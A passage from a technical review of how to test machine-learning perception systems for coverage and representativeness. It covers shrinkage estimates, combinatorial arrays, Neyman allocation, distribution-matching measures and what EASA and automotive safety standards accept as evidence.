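Resampling doesn't require a value of ρ. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 frames from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, so it draws 150 whole scenes at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the result from all their frames. It does this 2,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. This works only if there are some failures to resample. If the detector missed nobody, all 2,000 results would be zero, and the interval would have zero width despite the remaining uncertainty.

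### Borrowing strength from similar cells

A cell with 20 images says little by itself, but the results in similar cells may help. If the detector does well on icy streets in daylight and on dry streets at night, it probably doesn't miss half the pedestrians on icy streets at night. Hierarchical models use this idea by treating the miss rates of the cells as related, and moving each cell's result towards what the other cells suggest. A simple version is

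estimate = m + w × (x − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is the cell's measured miss rate, m is the average over all cells, τ is the standard deviation of true miss rates across cells, and σ is the standard error of x. Suppose m is 5%, τ is 2 percentage points, and a cell has 4 misses in 20 images. Its measured rate is 20%, but σ is about 4.9 points, so w is 0.14 and the estimate is 7.2%. With 80 misses in 400 images, w would be 0.77 and the estimate 16.6%.

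This makes the estimates better on average, but can hide the unusual cell that testers most want to find. If the true miss rate in the small cell is 20%, the estimate of 7.2% is far too low. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 misses in 20 images is 5.7% to 43.7%, which does include 20%.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give the model more information about which cells are similar. They predict each cell's result from indicators for its individual attribute values and for their exact combination. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the prediction simple unless the data justify more detail. Raising the penalty from zero moves the estimates from each cell's own measured result toward a single value for all cells. They choose the penalty by checking predictions on data left out of the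 fit.

In the Bosch model, a regression with only individual attribute values would have 18 coefficients, and adding all pairs would raise that to about 140. Either regression could be fitted with a few thousand images and would give an estimate for each of the 9,216 cells, including those with no images. But these estimates assume that higher-order interactions are small. In the earlier invented example of fog, night and occlusion, a regression limited to pairs would predict only about half the true miss rate, and if that cell had no images, the error could not be detected from the data.

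Herlihy and her co-authors tried their method on hospital records of diabetes patients, with a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew test sets of 5,000 patients and divided them by race, age and gender into 32 groups. Eight groups had fewer than ten patients, and only six patients were female, Hispanic and over 80. Structured regression and two simpler methods that shrink estimates towards an average were all substantially more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower, which is equivalent to having up to about 56% more data.

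The same study tested for differences between the groups and found none in the false negative rate, the share of returning patients whom the model failed to identify. Few patients in each group had returned, so Herlihy and her co-authors attribute this result to a lack of data and do not conclude that the groups were equal.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) uses the model's scores instead of just its right and wrong answers. Scores of 0.45 and 0.01 may both count as misses, but the first was much closer to a detection. In each of six kinds of simulated data, at least one of the paper's statistical models beat separate estimates for each group, with the largest gains in small groups. But a statistical model without interactions did much worse than separate estimates when the data contained interactions. The paper recommends checking each statistical model on held-out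 data and using separate estimates if it fits badly.

Its confidence intervals were slightly too narrow in the original experiments, and Herlihy and colleagues found them clearly too narrow on the diabetes data. Pedestrian detectors pose another difficulty because they may return no box for a person they miss, which leaves no score to analyse.

*Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) is the closest test with images. It estimated the accuracy of two gender classifiers on each of 4,096 combinations of portrait attributes, and of two animal classifiers on each of 320 combinations of animal and background. The method learns which combinations are similar and smooths the estimates between them. The table shows the average squared error of the estimates with 2,000 labelled images.

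| Classifier | One estimate for all combinations | Separate estimates | Smoothed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, small training set | 5.4 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Animals, large training set | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Gender, trained on IMDB portraits | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Gender, trained on CelebA portraits | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

For three of the four classifiers, separate estimates were worse than ignoring the attributes. Smoothing reduced their error by 9% to 35%, far less than the 80% average claimed in the paper's introduction. It helped more on the 50 combinations with the lowest accuracy, reducing error by 23% to 54%. But the "true" accuracy of a combination could come from as few as five images, and the comparison left out the rarest combinations, those with fewer than five.

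These results support using smoothed estimates to decide which cells to test next. A cell's own images are better evidence that the cell is safe, because they don't depend on an assumption about how cells resemble each other.

### Where to spend the next label

A fixed number of images per pair wastes effort on pairs that are clearly fine. A first round of 59 images per pair would take at least 1,180 images in the Bosch model. Each pair without a miss would have an upper limit of 5% on its miss rate, and the team could use the rest of its budget to test the pairs with misses.

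How many more a pair needs depends on its miss rate. Wiesbrock gives an approximation for estimating a small rate to within a margin d:

n ≥ (z / d)² × (measured miss rate)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), estimating a 5% miss rate to within 2 percentage points requires about 480 images, and estimating a 1% miss rate requires about 96. The second figure is too rough to rely on, since 96 images would contain only one miss on average.

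Piratla and colleagues automate the choice. After each result, their system picks the combination with the most uncertain accuracy and has a person label an image that probably belongs to it. In most of their comparisons, the full method reduced the error fastest. An earlier version of the same model often did worse than estimating each combination separately, because it assigned about the same uncertainty to combinations with very different numbers of images. Adaptive labelling therefore depends even more on good estimates of uncertainty than on good estimates of accuracy.

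If the team keeps adding images to a pair in adaptive rounds until the result looks acceptable, the stated confidence is too high, as in the two-step test with 299 and 473 images. The team can prevent this by using the early rounds to find and fix weaknesses, then testing the finished detector on a preset number of new images.

### One image per combination

Covering arrays come from software testing, where a test that triggers a faulty combination usually fails every time unless something masks the fault. Detectors often fail on only some images of a combination. If the failure rate is f, the chance of at least one failure in n independent images is

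1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate of 20%, the team needs 14 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. SMIRK's detector missed 22% of the pedestrians in edge-of-frame images, so 13 of those images would have been enough for the same chance.

Arrays of higher strength also repeat each pair. In the Bosch model, a three-way array must include every combination of street condition and time of day with each of the three kinds of sky, so each pair of street condition and time of day appears at least three times. The table shows the chance of seeing a failure on icy streets at night if the detector fails on 20% of such images, regardless of their other attributes.

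| Array | Tests from PICT | Guaranteed images of the pair | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 21 | 1 | 20% |
| Three-way | 73 | 3 | 49% |
| Four-way | 210 | 9 | 87% |
| Five-way | 544 | 18 | 98% |

A team that cares only about pairs can require a set number of images of each pair. Getting fourteen images of every pair takes between 280 and 294 images in total, about half as many as the five-way array.

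For very large models, repetition adds proportionally even fewer tests. Calbert and Dougherty prove that, for a fixed t and number of values, the required number of tests grows in proportion to log k + λ, where k is the number of attributes. With 2,000 attributes of seven values each, their bound is about 5.96 million tests for covering every six-way combination once and about 9.07 million for covering each ten times, an increase of only 52%. The increase is this small because an array that covers every combination once has already covered most of them many times.

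Fourteen images per pair are enough to screen for severe weaknesses, but too few to show that the miss rate is low. Even if the detector finds every pedestrian in all 14, the upper limit on its miss rate for that pair is 19%.

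## Should a test set weight cells equally or by their frequency in operation?

If a team puts the same number of images in every cell, icy nights will make up a far larger share of the test set than of its cars' driving. This helps the team find weaknesses in the detector, but the average miss rate over the test set is not the rate to expect in operation. Such a test set may be complete, in that it contains every required value and combination, but it is not representative, because its proportions don't match those expected in operation.

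Gladisch and colleagues assume that a test set for a safety-critical function must contain every known, relevant effect, and they care more about each individual test result than about an aggregate. On this view, failing to detect a child on an icy street matters even if icy streets are rare.

Wiesbrock disagrees about what a single failure means. He judges a neural network by its failure rate, because someone can always find an image it gets wrong. That rate depends on the population of images, and a test set chosen for its combinations doesn't match the population a customer has in mind. He therefore considers the results of combinatorial testing invalid unless testers add information about how often each combination occurs.

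Whether to weight cells equally or by frequency depends largely on what the team wants to claim. A team needs images of icy nights to claim that its detector copes with them. If it wants to claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of the pedestrians in a city, it also needs to know how common icy nights are there.

### One classifier, three accuracies

Wiesbrock's cat-and-dog classifier correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The developer has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy, and two testers each check that figure with 1,000 pictures.

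| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German mix | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would accept the classifier and the other would reject it, although neither made a mistake in measuring. The German mix assumes three dogs for every four cats. Neither tester needs new pictures to get the right answer, because each can measure the accuracy for dogs and cats separately and then weight the two results:

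3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%

The weighting makes the result less precise. The tester with only 100 dogs now relies on them for 43% of the result, so her standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 random pictures. Her 1,000 pictures give the same precision as about 335 random ones.

The same correction works for larger test sets. Each image in cell i receives the weight

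w_i = φ_i / (n_i / n)

where φ_i is the cell's share in operation, n_i is the number of test images in the cell, and n is the total. If n_i is zero, the weight is undefined, because no weight can make up for a cell without images. Wiesbrock therefore requires some test data for every cell that occurs with more than negligible probability. His method of making a test set representative depends on its being complete.

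The 21 pairwise tests for the Bosch intersection don't meet this condition, since they cover at most 21 of the 9,216 valid cells. Weighting pairs instead of cells doesn't help, because pairs overlap and each image would count 45 times. The team would have to merge cells into broader groups and assume that the few tests in each group represent the rest of it.

### Adding probabilities to an ontology

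The shares φ_i can come from an operational profile, which is the software engineering term for a probabilistic description of expected use. *DeepSample* (2024) applies the term to neural networks. Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed a version for complex environments in *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies* (2024), and Wiesbrock developed it further in his 2026 report. A probabilistically extended ontology consists of an ontology and a probability for each cell in the partition that the ontology defines. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the cell "black dog" has the probability 1/7.

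Nobody could type in probabilities for billions of cells, so the modeller supplies two simpler kinds of information.

1. **Frequencies of single attributes.** In the railway model, for example, 10% of tracks are urban and 40% are freight lines.
2. **Dependencies between attributes.** High-speed lines tend to have longer, straighter sections. Both track types and curves have a natural order, so the modeller can simply mark the dependency as "linear", with some random variation if desired.

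An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that matches the required frequencies and dependencies. It stores the result as a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities for one attribute depend on the values already chosen for others. To produce an abstract test case, the software draws one attribute value at a time from the graph. It then picks concrete numbers, such as the radius of a curve, at random from the range that each value represents.

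Dependencies between attributes can greatly affect how often rare cells occur. Suppose 5% of pedestrians walk on icy streets and 20% walk at night. If the two were independent, 1% would walk on icy streets at night, but with dependence the share could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

Wiesbrock also wants customers to use such a model as a requirements document. A requirement such as "90% accuracy in Germany" then has a definite meaning, and an auditor who doubts one of the frequencies can check it against statistics.

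### The experiments behind the argument

Wiesbrock cites an earlier experiment as evidence against purely combinatorial selection. In *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (2024), Grube, Massah and colleagues compared t-way selection with selection from a probabilistically extended ontology, and concluded that the statistical properties of the test data strongly influence the results. Wiesbrock and Großmann, who were both on that team, describe two experiments of this kind.

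One experiment used an object detector, photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and a small ontology of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. The researchers compared two-, three- and four-way selections with random samples of the same size. They found that the selected images resembled the full dataset less as t, the number of attributes combined, rose. They conclude that t-way testing "will never reproduce" the quality figures a developer reports.

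The other used a network that recognizes attributes of pedestrians. Its developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Choosing images evenly across the combinations gave a clearly different figure. Choosing them so that each individual label had the right frequency gave a figure much closer to the reported one, and it made little difference whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from the researchers' own estimates. Adding dependencies between the labels brought the figure even closer.

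"Never" is too strong, because a team with images in every cell can reweight the cells. The pedestrian experiment also took its test images from the training dataset and used the developer's figure as the benchmark. It shows that a sample with roughly the same mix as a dataset gives roughly the same average, which is true of any classifier, but it can't show that either average holds on a real street.

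More usefully, rough estimates of the frequencies were good enough. But this may apply only to common labels, because a rare cell hardly affects an accuracy of 95.5% unless its estimated frequency is badly wrong.

### Separate cells and a weighted sum

A team can report every cell separately, as Gladisch and colleagues would want, and still estimate the overall miss rate that interests Wiesbrock. If x_i is the number of misses among the n_i images in cell i, the estimate is

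overall miss rate ≈ Σ φ_i × x_i / n_i

With independent images, the measured rate in a cell has the variance p_i(1 − p_i) / n_i, where p_i is the true miss rate. Multiplying a result by φ_i multiplies its variance by φ_i², and the variances of independent results add up. So

variance = Σ φ_i² × s_i² / n_i, with s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i))

Suppose the team can afford n images in total. One more image in cell i reduces the variance by about φ_i² s_i² / n_i². If this reduction is larger in one cell than in another, the team should move an image to the cell where it helps more. At the best allocation no such move helps, which means that φ_i s_i / n_i is the same in every cell:

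n_i = n × φ_i s_i / Σ φ_j s_j

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. A cell receives more images if it is common or if its results vary a lot.

Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, but their formula uses the variance s_i² where it should use the standard deviation s_i. Putting their version into the variance formula gives Σ φ_i s_i² / n, the same variance as allocating images in proportion to frequency. Their rule therefore moves images to cells with high miss rates but makes the overall estimate no more precise than proportional allocation does.

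The formula also needs miss rates, which the team doesn't know yet. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest estimating them with a first round of random tests. If a cell has no misses in that round, they assume a miss rate of 1 / (n_i + 1), since a rate of zero would give the cell no further images.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) calls proportional allocation safe but possibly suboptimal. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that dividing vision datasets into groups before sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, and that Neyman allocation sometimes reduces it further. It formed the groups by clustering the model's predictions, so the savings may be smaller for groups defined by attributes such as weather.

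### A rare, dangerous cell

Here is an invented example with three cells.

| Cell | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate | Contribution to the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Other conditions | 9.9% | 0.5% | 0.050% |
| Icy night | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |

The overall miss rate is 0.18%. The next table shows how precisely the team could measure it with 10,000 images. Standard errors are in percentage points.

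| Allocation | Dry day | Other | Icy night | Standard error, overall | Standard error, icy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 990 | 10 | 0.040 | 15.5 |
| Neyman | 7,920 | 1,944 | 136 | 0.036 | 4.2 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.051 | 0.8 |

Proportional allocation leaves only ten images of icy nights, too few to tell whether the detector misses a fifth of pedestrians in those conditions or more than half. Equal allocation measures the miss rate on icy nights very well but gives the least precise overall rate. Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall rate, and its 136 images of icy nights are also enough to show that those conditions are a serious problem.

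The team could go further and guarantee 300 images of icy nights, then allocate the remaining 9,700 by Neyman's rule. The overall standard error would rise only from 0.0359 to 0.0361 percentage points, but thousands of such guarantees would raise it noticeably.

The same idea works for individual images. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents a method that favours images the network is likely to get wrong, then corrects the estimate for the uneven selection. In the simplest such correction, an image that was three times as likely to be sampled counts a third as much. The team sees more failures and still gets an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

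Weighting by frequency alone also leaves out how much harm a miss does. Wiesbrock defines risk as the severity of the damage multiplied by the probability of the failure. Suppose a miss on an icy night does ten times as much harm as any other, because the car can't stop in time. Icy nights then account for 22% of the misses but 74% of the expected harm. To estimate harm instead of misses, the team should multiply each φ_i by the severity of a miss in that cell. Neyman's rule then assigns about 1,200 images to icy nights.

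### When the frequency is wrong by a factor of ten

Weather records can show how often streets are icy, but not how many people cross them at night, so the 0.1% could easily be wrong. The table keeps the miss rates the same and changes only the share of icy nights, with dry days making up the difference.

| True share of icy nights | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% |
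| 1% | 0.54% |

Suppose the detector must miss no more than 0.25% of pedestrians. Using the assumed share of 0.1%, the team would typically measure a miss rate of 0.18%, with an upper limit of 0.24% at 95% confidence, and accept the detector. If the true share is 1%, the detector misses more than twice as many pedestrians as the requirement allows.

Testing more images would not reduce the error of 0.36 percentage points, which is ten times the standard error. A confidence interval for the overall rate accounts for chance variation in the tests but not for error in the frequencies. The team should therefore calculate the overall rate for every plausible set of frequencies, and use the worst rate if it can't resolve the uncertainty about them.

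The 40% miss rate on icy nights is the same in all three rows. Anyone who saw this rate next to the overall rate would have reason to investigate or to exclude icy nights from the operational design domain.

Some groups need their own requirement, such as people with dark skin in Wiesbrock's railway example. To test such a group, Wiesbrock fixes the attribute that defines it and rescales the probabilities of the remaining cells so that they add up to one. In 2024 he and Großmann had proposed giving all skin colours equal weight in the test set. Equal weights would not help in the railway example, because the two groups there are already equally large.

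### Relative altitude in a collision-avoidance study

Testers can also check directly whether a dataset has the intended proportions. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this in August 2026 with simulation data for two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The networks receive numbers, such as relative altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest, instead of images, so they are not perception systems. The statistical measures would work the same way for image attributes.

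The study divides each variable into bins and compares the observed share q_i of the data in each bin with a target share p_i. It considers three measures, where n is the number of data points:

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)
- chi-squared = n × Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i
- Cramér's V = √(chi-squared / n)

All three are zero if the shares match exactly. KL divergence rises sharply when a bin that should contain data has almost none. Suppose the target is 70% clear weather, 25% rain and 5% fog, and a dataset has 75%, 24.9% and 0.1%. The KL divergence is then 0.15, but it would be close to zero without the shortage of fog. If a bin is empty, the divergence is infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace an empty bin's share with one in a million.

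Chi-squared grows with the size of the dataset. If the shares are 70.2%, 24.8% and 5%, it is 0.02 for 1,000 images but 43 for 1.97 million, and any value above 6 counts as a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Cramér's V is 0.005 in both cases. The collision-avoidance data had 1.97 million rows for each network, and chi-squared rejected even a variable that followed its target almost perfectly. The team therefore used the other two measures. These are the results for the network that gives vertical advice, with the team's own ratings:

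| Variable | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |

The altitude data cover almost the whole range from 2,800 feet below the other aircraft to 2,800 feet above it, but most lie within 500 feet. The target distribution is a much broader bell curve. A dataset can therefore fill nearly nine-tenths of its bins and still have proportions far from the target. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two ratings to the empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence.

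The "good" rating is doubtful, though. By the formula above, a bin with almost no data adds nearly its whole target share to V². Since V² is 0.1682², or 0.028, such bins could hold only about 3% of the target. In a dataset of this size, that would limit the KL divergence to about 0.4, far below the published 1.04.

The two figures are more consistent if the calculation also divided chi-squared by the number of bins minus one, and the paper's discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom. Without that division, V would be about 1.7, which clearly fails on the paper's scale. Either way, altitude fails the study's first condition, which requires data in every bin.

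The targets are uncertain too. The team chose them from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, and concedes that the altitude target was probably too broad, because real encounters concentrate near small differences in altitude. The failure may therefore be due as much to the target as to the data.

The study also compares one variable at a time. An image dataset could match its targets for both weather and time of day and still contain no rainy nights, so the team plans to check combinations separately.

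It would check combinations second, arguing that adding data to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier check. But adding data can't remove an existing combination, whereas adding rare combinations does change the proportions. It makes more sense to fill in the missing combinations first and then correct the proportions, either with more images of common conditions or with weights.

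## What do safety standards accept as evidence of coverage?

A developer who has measured coverage and miss rates still has to convince an assessor that the figures are good enough, and safety standards give little guidance on what figures would be. The most specific guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which expects developers to cover all pairs of operating conditions but doesn't say how many images each pair needs.

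### Four standards for road vehicles

Cheng and colleagues cite ISO 26262's recommendation to analyse equivalence classes, which is one item in a table of methods for deriving software tests. The developer has to decide what the classes are. The standard deals mainly with faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error, but a detector can miss a pedestrian when neither is present.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, and it lets developers set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, including the data used for training and testing. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets no pass mark but requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended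 use.

None of the four standards prescribes a value of t, a coverage percentage or a number of images per cell, so developers have to choose all three and defend their choices.

### EASA on complete and representative data

EASA published the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. It consists largely of numbered objectives, most of them followed by "anticipated means of compliance", which describe how EASA expects developers to meet them. Five of the objectives lead from the operational design domain (ODD) to a claim of coverage:

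- DA-03: define the parameters of the ODD for the part of the system that contains the model.
- DA-04: write down requirements for the data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the test set.
- DA-07: validate those requirements. Experts should review whether the list of parameters is complete and whether the ranges are right.
- DM-07: check the data against the requirements.
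- DM-08: confirm at the end that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate, and that the test set covers the whole ODD.

The ODD in this list describes the model's inputs, so it can include properties such as image brightness. That makes it a better source of attributes for a perception test than a road taxonomy, which describes where a vehicle may drive.

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the input space into "hyper-cubes", or cells, and counting the data points in each. The developer chooses how finely to divide each parameter, and EASA gives no minimum count. It concedes that most assessments of completeness will need extensive expert work. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded MLEAP, a two-year project on suitable methods. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* includes a grid for choosing among them.

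EASA also suggests projecting the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and looking for gaps. It expects the points to fill the plot evenly, but it also expects the data to follow the right distribution. These aims conflict if some conditions, such as icy nights, are rare. Developers could fill the gaps and then weight the results, but EASA does not discuss that option in this part of the paper.

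EASA warns that named attributes may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background, and it mentions methods that compare the images themselves. It also wants test data to be real where possible, with synthetic data as a supplement, for instance at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope.

### Three readings of "all pairs"

In Objective LM-16, EASA asks developers only to confirm that they have finished verifying the trained model. Pairwise coverage appears in the anticipated means of compliance, which include an evaluation of the model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". EASA repeats the phrase under Objective IMP-12 for the model as implemented in the final system. Stefani and colleagues write, slightly inaccurately, that LM-16 itself anticipates pairwise coverage.

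EASA therefore suggests t = 2 as part of one way to meet an objective, but it does not explain what covering a pair of parameters involves. The number of combinations to test depends heavily on whether it means covering each pair of parameters once or every valid pair of their values. In the Bosch model of a child at an intersection, the ten attributes form 45 pairs, while their values form 321 valid pairs.

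| Reading | Fewest images |
|---|---|
| Every pair of attributes has some value in the test set | 1 |
| Every valid pair of values appears in the test set | 20 or 21 |
| Every valid pair of values has enough images to support a miss rate below 1% | about 6,000 |

The first reading makes no sense because every image has a value for every attribute. Stefani and colleagues adopt the second, which is the usual meaning of pairwise coverage. But EASA mentions the pairs as part of evaluating performance, and one image per pair gives almost no evidence of performance. The third reading fits that purpose better. The 1% limit, the 95% confidence level behind the 6,000 images and the assumption of no misses are examples and do not come from EASA.

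A developer can also report full pairwise coverage after different amounts of testing, depending on how many ranges they choose for each parameter. For ten parameters, six images can cover all pairs if each parameter has two ranges, but at least 100 are needed if each has ten.

### Bounds and sample sizes

Another objective, LM-04, comes closer to specifying a sample size. It calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. Each bound has a tolerance ε for this gap and a probability δ that the gap exceeds ε, but EASA sets neither value.

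One formula in the paper bounds the gap by

√((d × ln(2N / d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. If d were equal to the 7.5 million parameters of SMIRK's pedestrian detector, keeping the gap below one percentage point would take about 930 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

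For now, EASA points to bounds that depend on a large separate test set. For example, 299 images without a miss support a miss rate below 1%. EASA also warns that a test set may no longer be valid once a developer changes the data or the model in response to its results. A team that found one weak attribute pair in a test on 6,000 images might have to collect another 6,000 after fixing it.

EASA says the developer should also define and document the acceptable levels for the model's stability and robustness, since these generally depend on the use case.

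### Rules still in draft

EASA is still turning this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

EASA's first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

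The third issue of the *Concept Paper* extends the guidance to more automated systems and to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

The aviation industry is also writing its own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both develop aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), listed June 2026 as the target publication date. But EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report that June.

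The delay matters for coverage because EASA expects to refine its means of compliance for data requirements as this and other standards progress. Until then, the developer and assessor have to agree on what "all pairs" means for each system.

### SMIRK's route from ODD to claim

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian detector in 2022. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, which prescribes 34 documents and other artifacts. The team released SMIRK and its safety case as open source, so outsiders can follow the argument from the ODD to the claim. SMIRK is a demonstrator, and the team stresses that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

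| Step | Choice or result | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | rural roads, clear daytime weather, no other traffic | which conditions to exclude |
| Attribute groups | pedestrians who are close, running, male or at the edge of the frame, among others | which properties might affect detection |
| Distance ranges | cut points at 25 and 50 metres | where performance is likely to change |
| Test images | 139,526 images from a simulator | whether simulated pedestrians look enough like real ones |
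| Scoring | confidence of at least 0.448, overlap of at least 0.5 | what counts as a detection |
| Test result | 191 misses, 169 of them at the edge of the frame | none, given the choices above |
| Claim | the detector is safe enough for SMIRK within its ODD | whether the results justify the claim |

Only the count of misses is a plain measurement. The other steps may all be reasonable, but another team could follow the same method and make different choices.

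If the limit on misses were 1%, the detector would pass on average, since it missed 0.14% of all pedestrians, but it would fail if the limit applied to each group, since it missed 22% of those at the edge of the frame. A developer could plausibly argue that these misses are harmless when the pedestrian is 60 metres away, because a person who walks into view is soon fully visible. But when a pedestrian enters the frame just in front of the car, a later detection comes too late. To judge how serious the misses are, the team would need the miss rate for pedestrians who are both close and at the edge, which separate results for distance and frame position don't provide.

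EASA's suggestion to cover pairs would help here only if the parameters included frame position, which is not among the attributes of SMIRK's driving scenarios. A test report could show good results for all 216 pairs of those attributes' values and still not identify the group with nearly all the misses.

### Should a standard fix the numbers?

A common threshold would make it harder for developers to choose a limit that their model already meets. For a similar reason, EASA tells developers to set their requirements before they choose a statistical technique, so that they don't justify the result afterwards. A common threshold would also help assessors treat competitors equally. At present, a company that tests ten ranges per parameter spends far more than one that tests two, but both can claim the same coverage.

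For the most critical aviation software, DO-178C guidance calls for 100% modified condition/decision coverage, a strict measure of code coverage that makes little sense for neural networks. In ordinary software, that percentage has a fixed meaning because the code determines which conditions and decisions the tests must cover. For attribute coverage, the developer chooses which attributes to list, so a required percentage has no fixed meaning unless the standard also specifies the attributes and their ranges. A list that detailed would suit only one kind of system, such as pedestrian detectors for cars.

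Numerical limits on representativeness have a similar weakness. Stefani and colleagues propose a scale for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a dataset and its target proportions, on which anything below 0.05 is excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 is good, 0.30 to 0.50 is poor and 0.50 or more is a fail. They stress that these are not regulatory limits. Suppose 5% of the images should show fog and none do, while the other conditions keep their relative proportions. The team replaces the zero proportion of an empty group with one in a million, which gives a divergence of 0.49, or "poor". Replacing it with one in a thousand gives 0.148, or "good", for the same images. A standard that adopted the scale would also have to specify the replacement value, and preferably require at least some images of fog.

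Pass-or-fail significance tests are no more robust. Stefani and colleagues describe a joint study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which compared the time aircraft spent in different phases of flight with target distributions. The tests could reject data that appeared to match the targets well when plotted, and changing the significance level could change the result.

The right limit also depends on whether a driver can compensate for a miss. SMIRK assists a driver who is still responsible for braking, while a driverless car has nobody to brake if it misses a pedestrian. The driverless car therefore needs a stricter limit to be safe, but applying that limit to driver aids as well might keep useful ones off the road.

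These objections are strong against a universal coverage percentage but weaker against minimum rules for how developers test. A standard could require developers to declare their attributes, ranges and miss-rate limits before testing, report results for each pair separately, and use a set confidence level. It could then add numerical requirements for particular uses, where regulators know the consequences of a miss.

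Such numbers would fit naturally into the coverage measure of Cheng and colleagues, who suggest that experts or authorities could supply the attributes and weight them by importance. For a pedestrian detector, for example, an authority could give "night" a weight of 20 and "partly hidden" a weight of 15. The weights multiply, so developers would need 300 images of partly hidden pedestrians at night. If those images were independent and the detector missed nobody, they would be just enough to support a miss rate below 1% for that pair of attributes.
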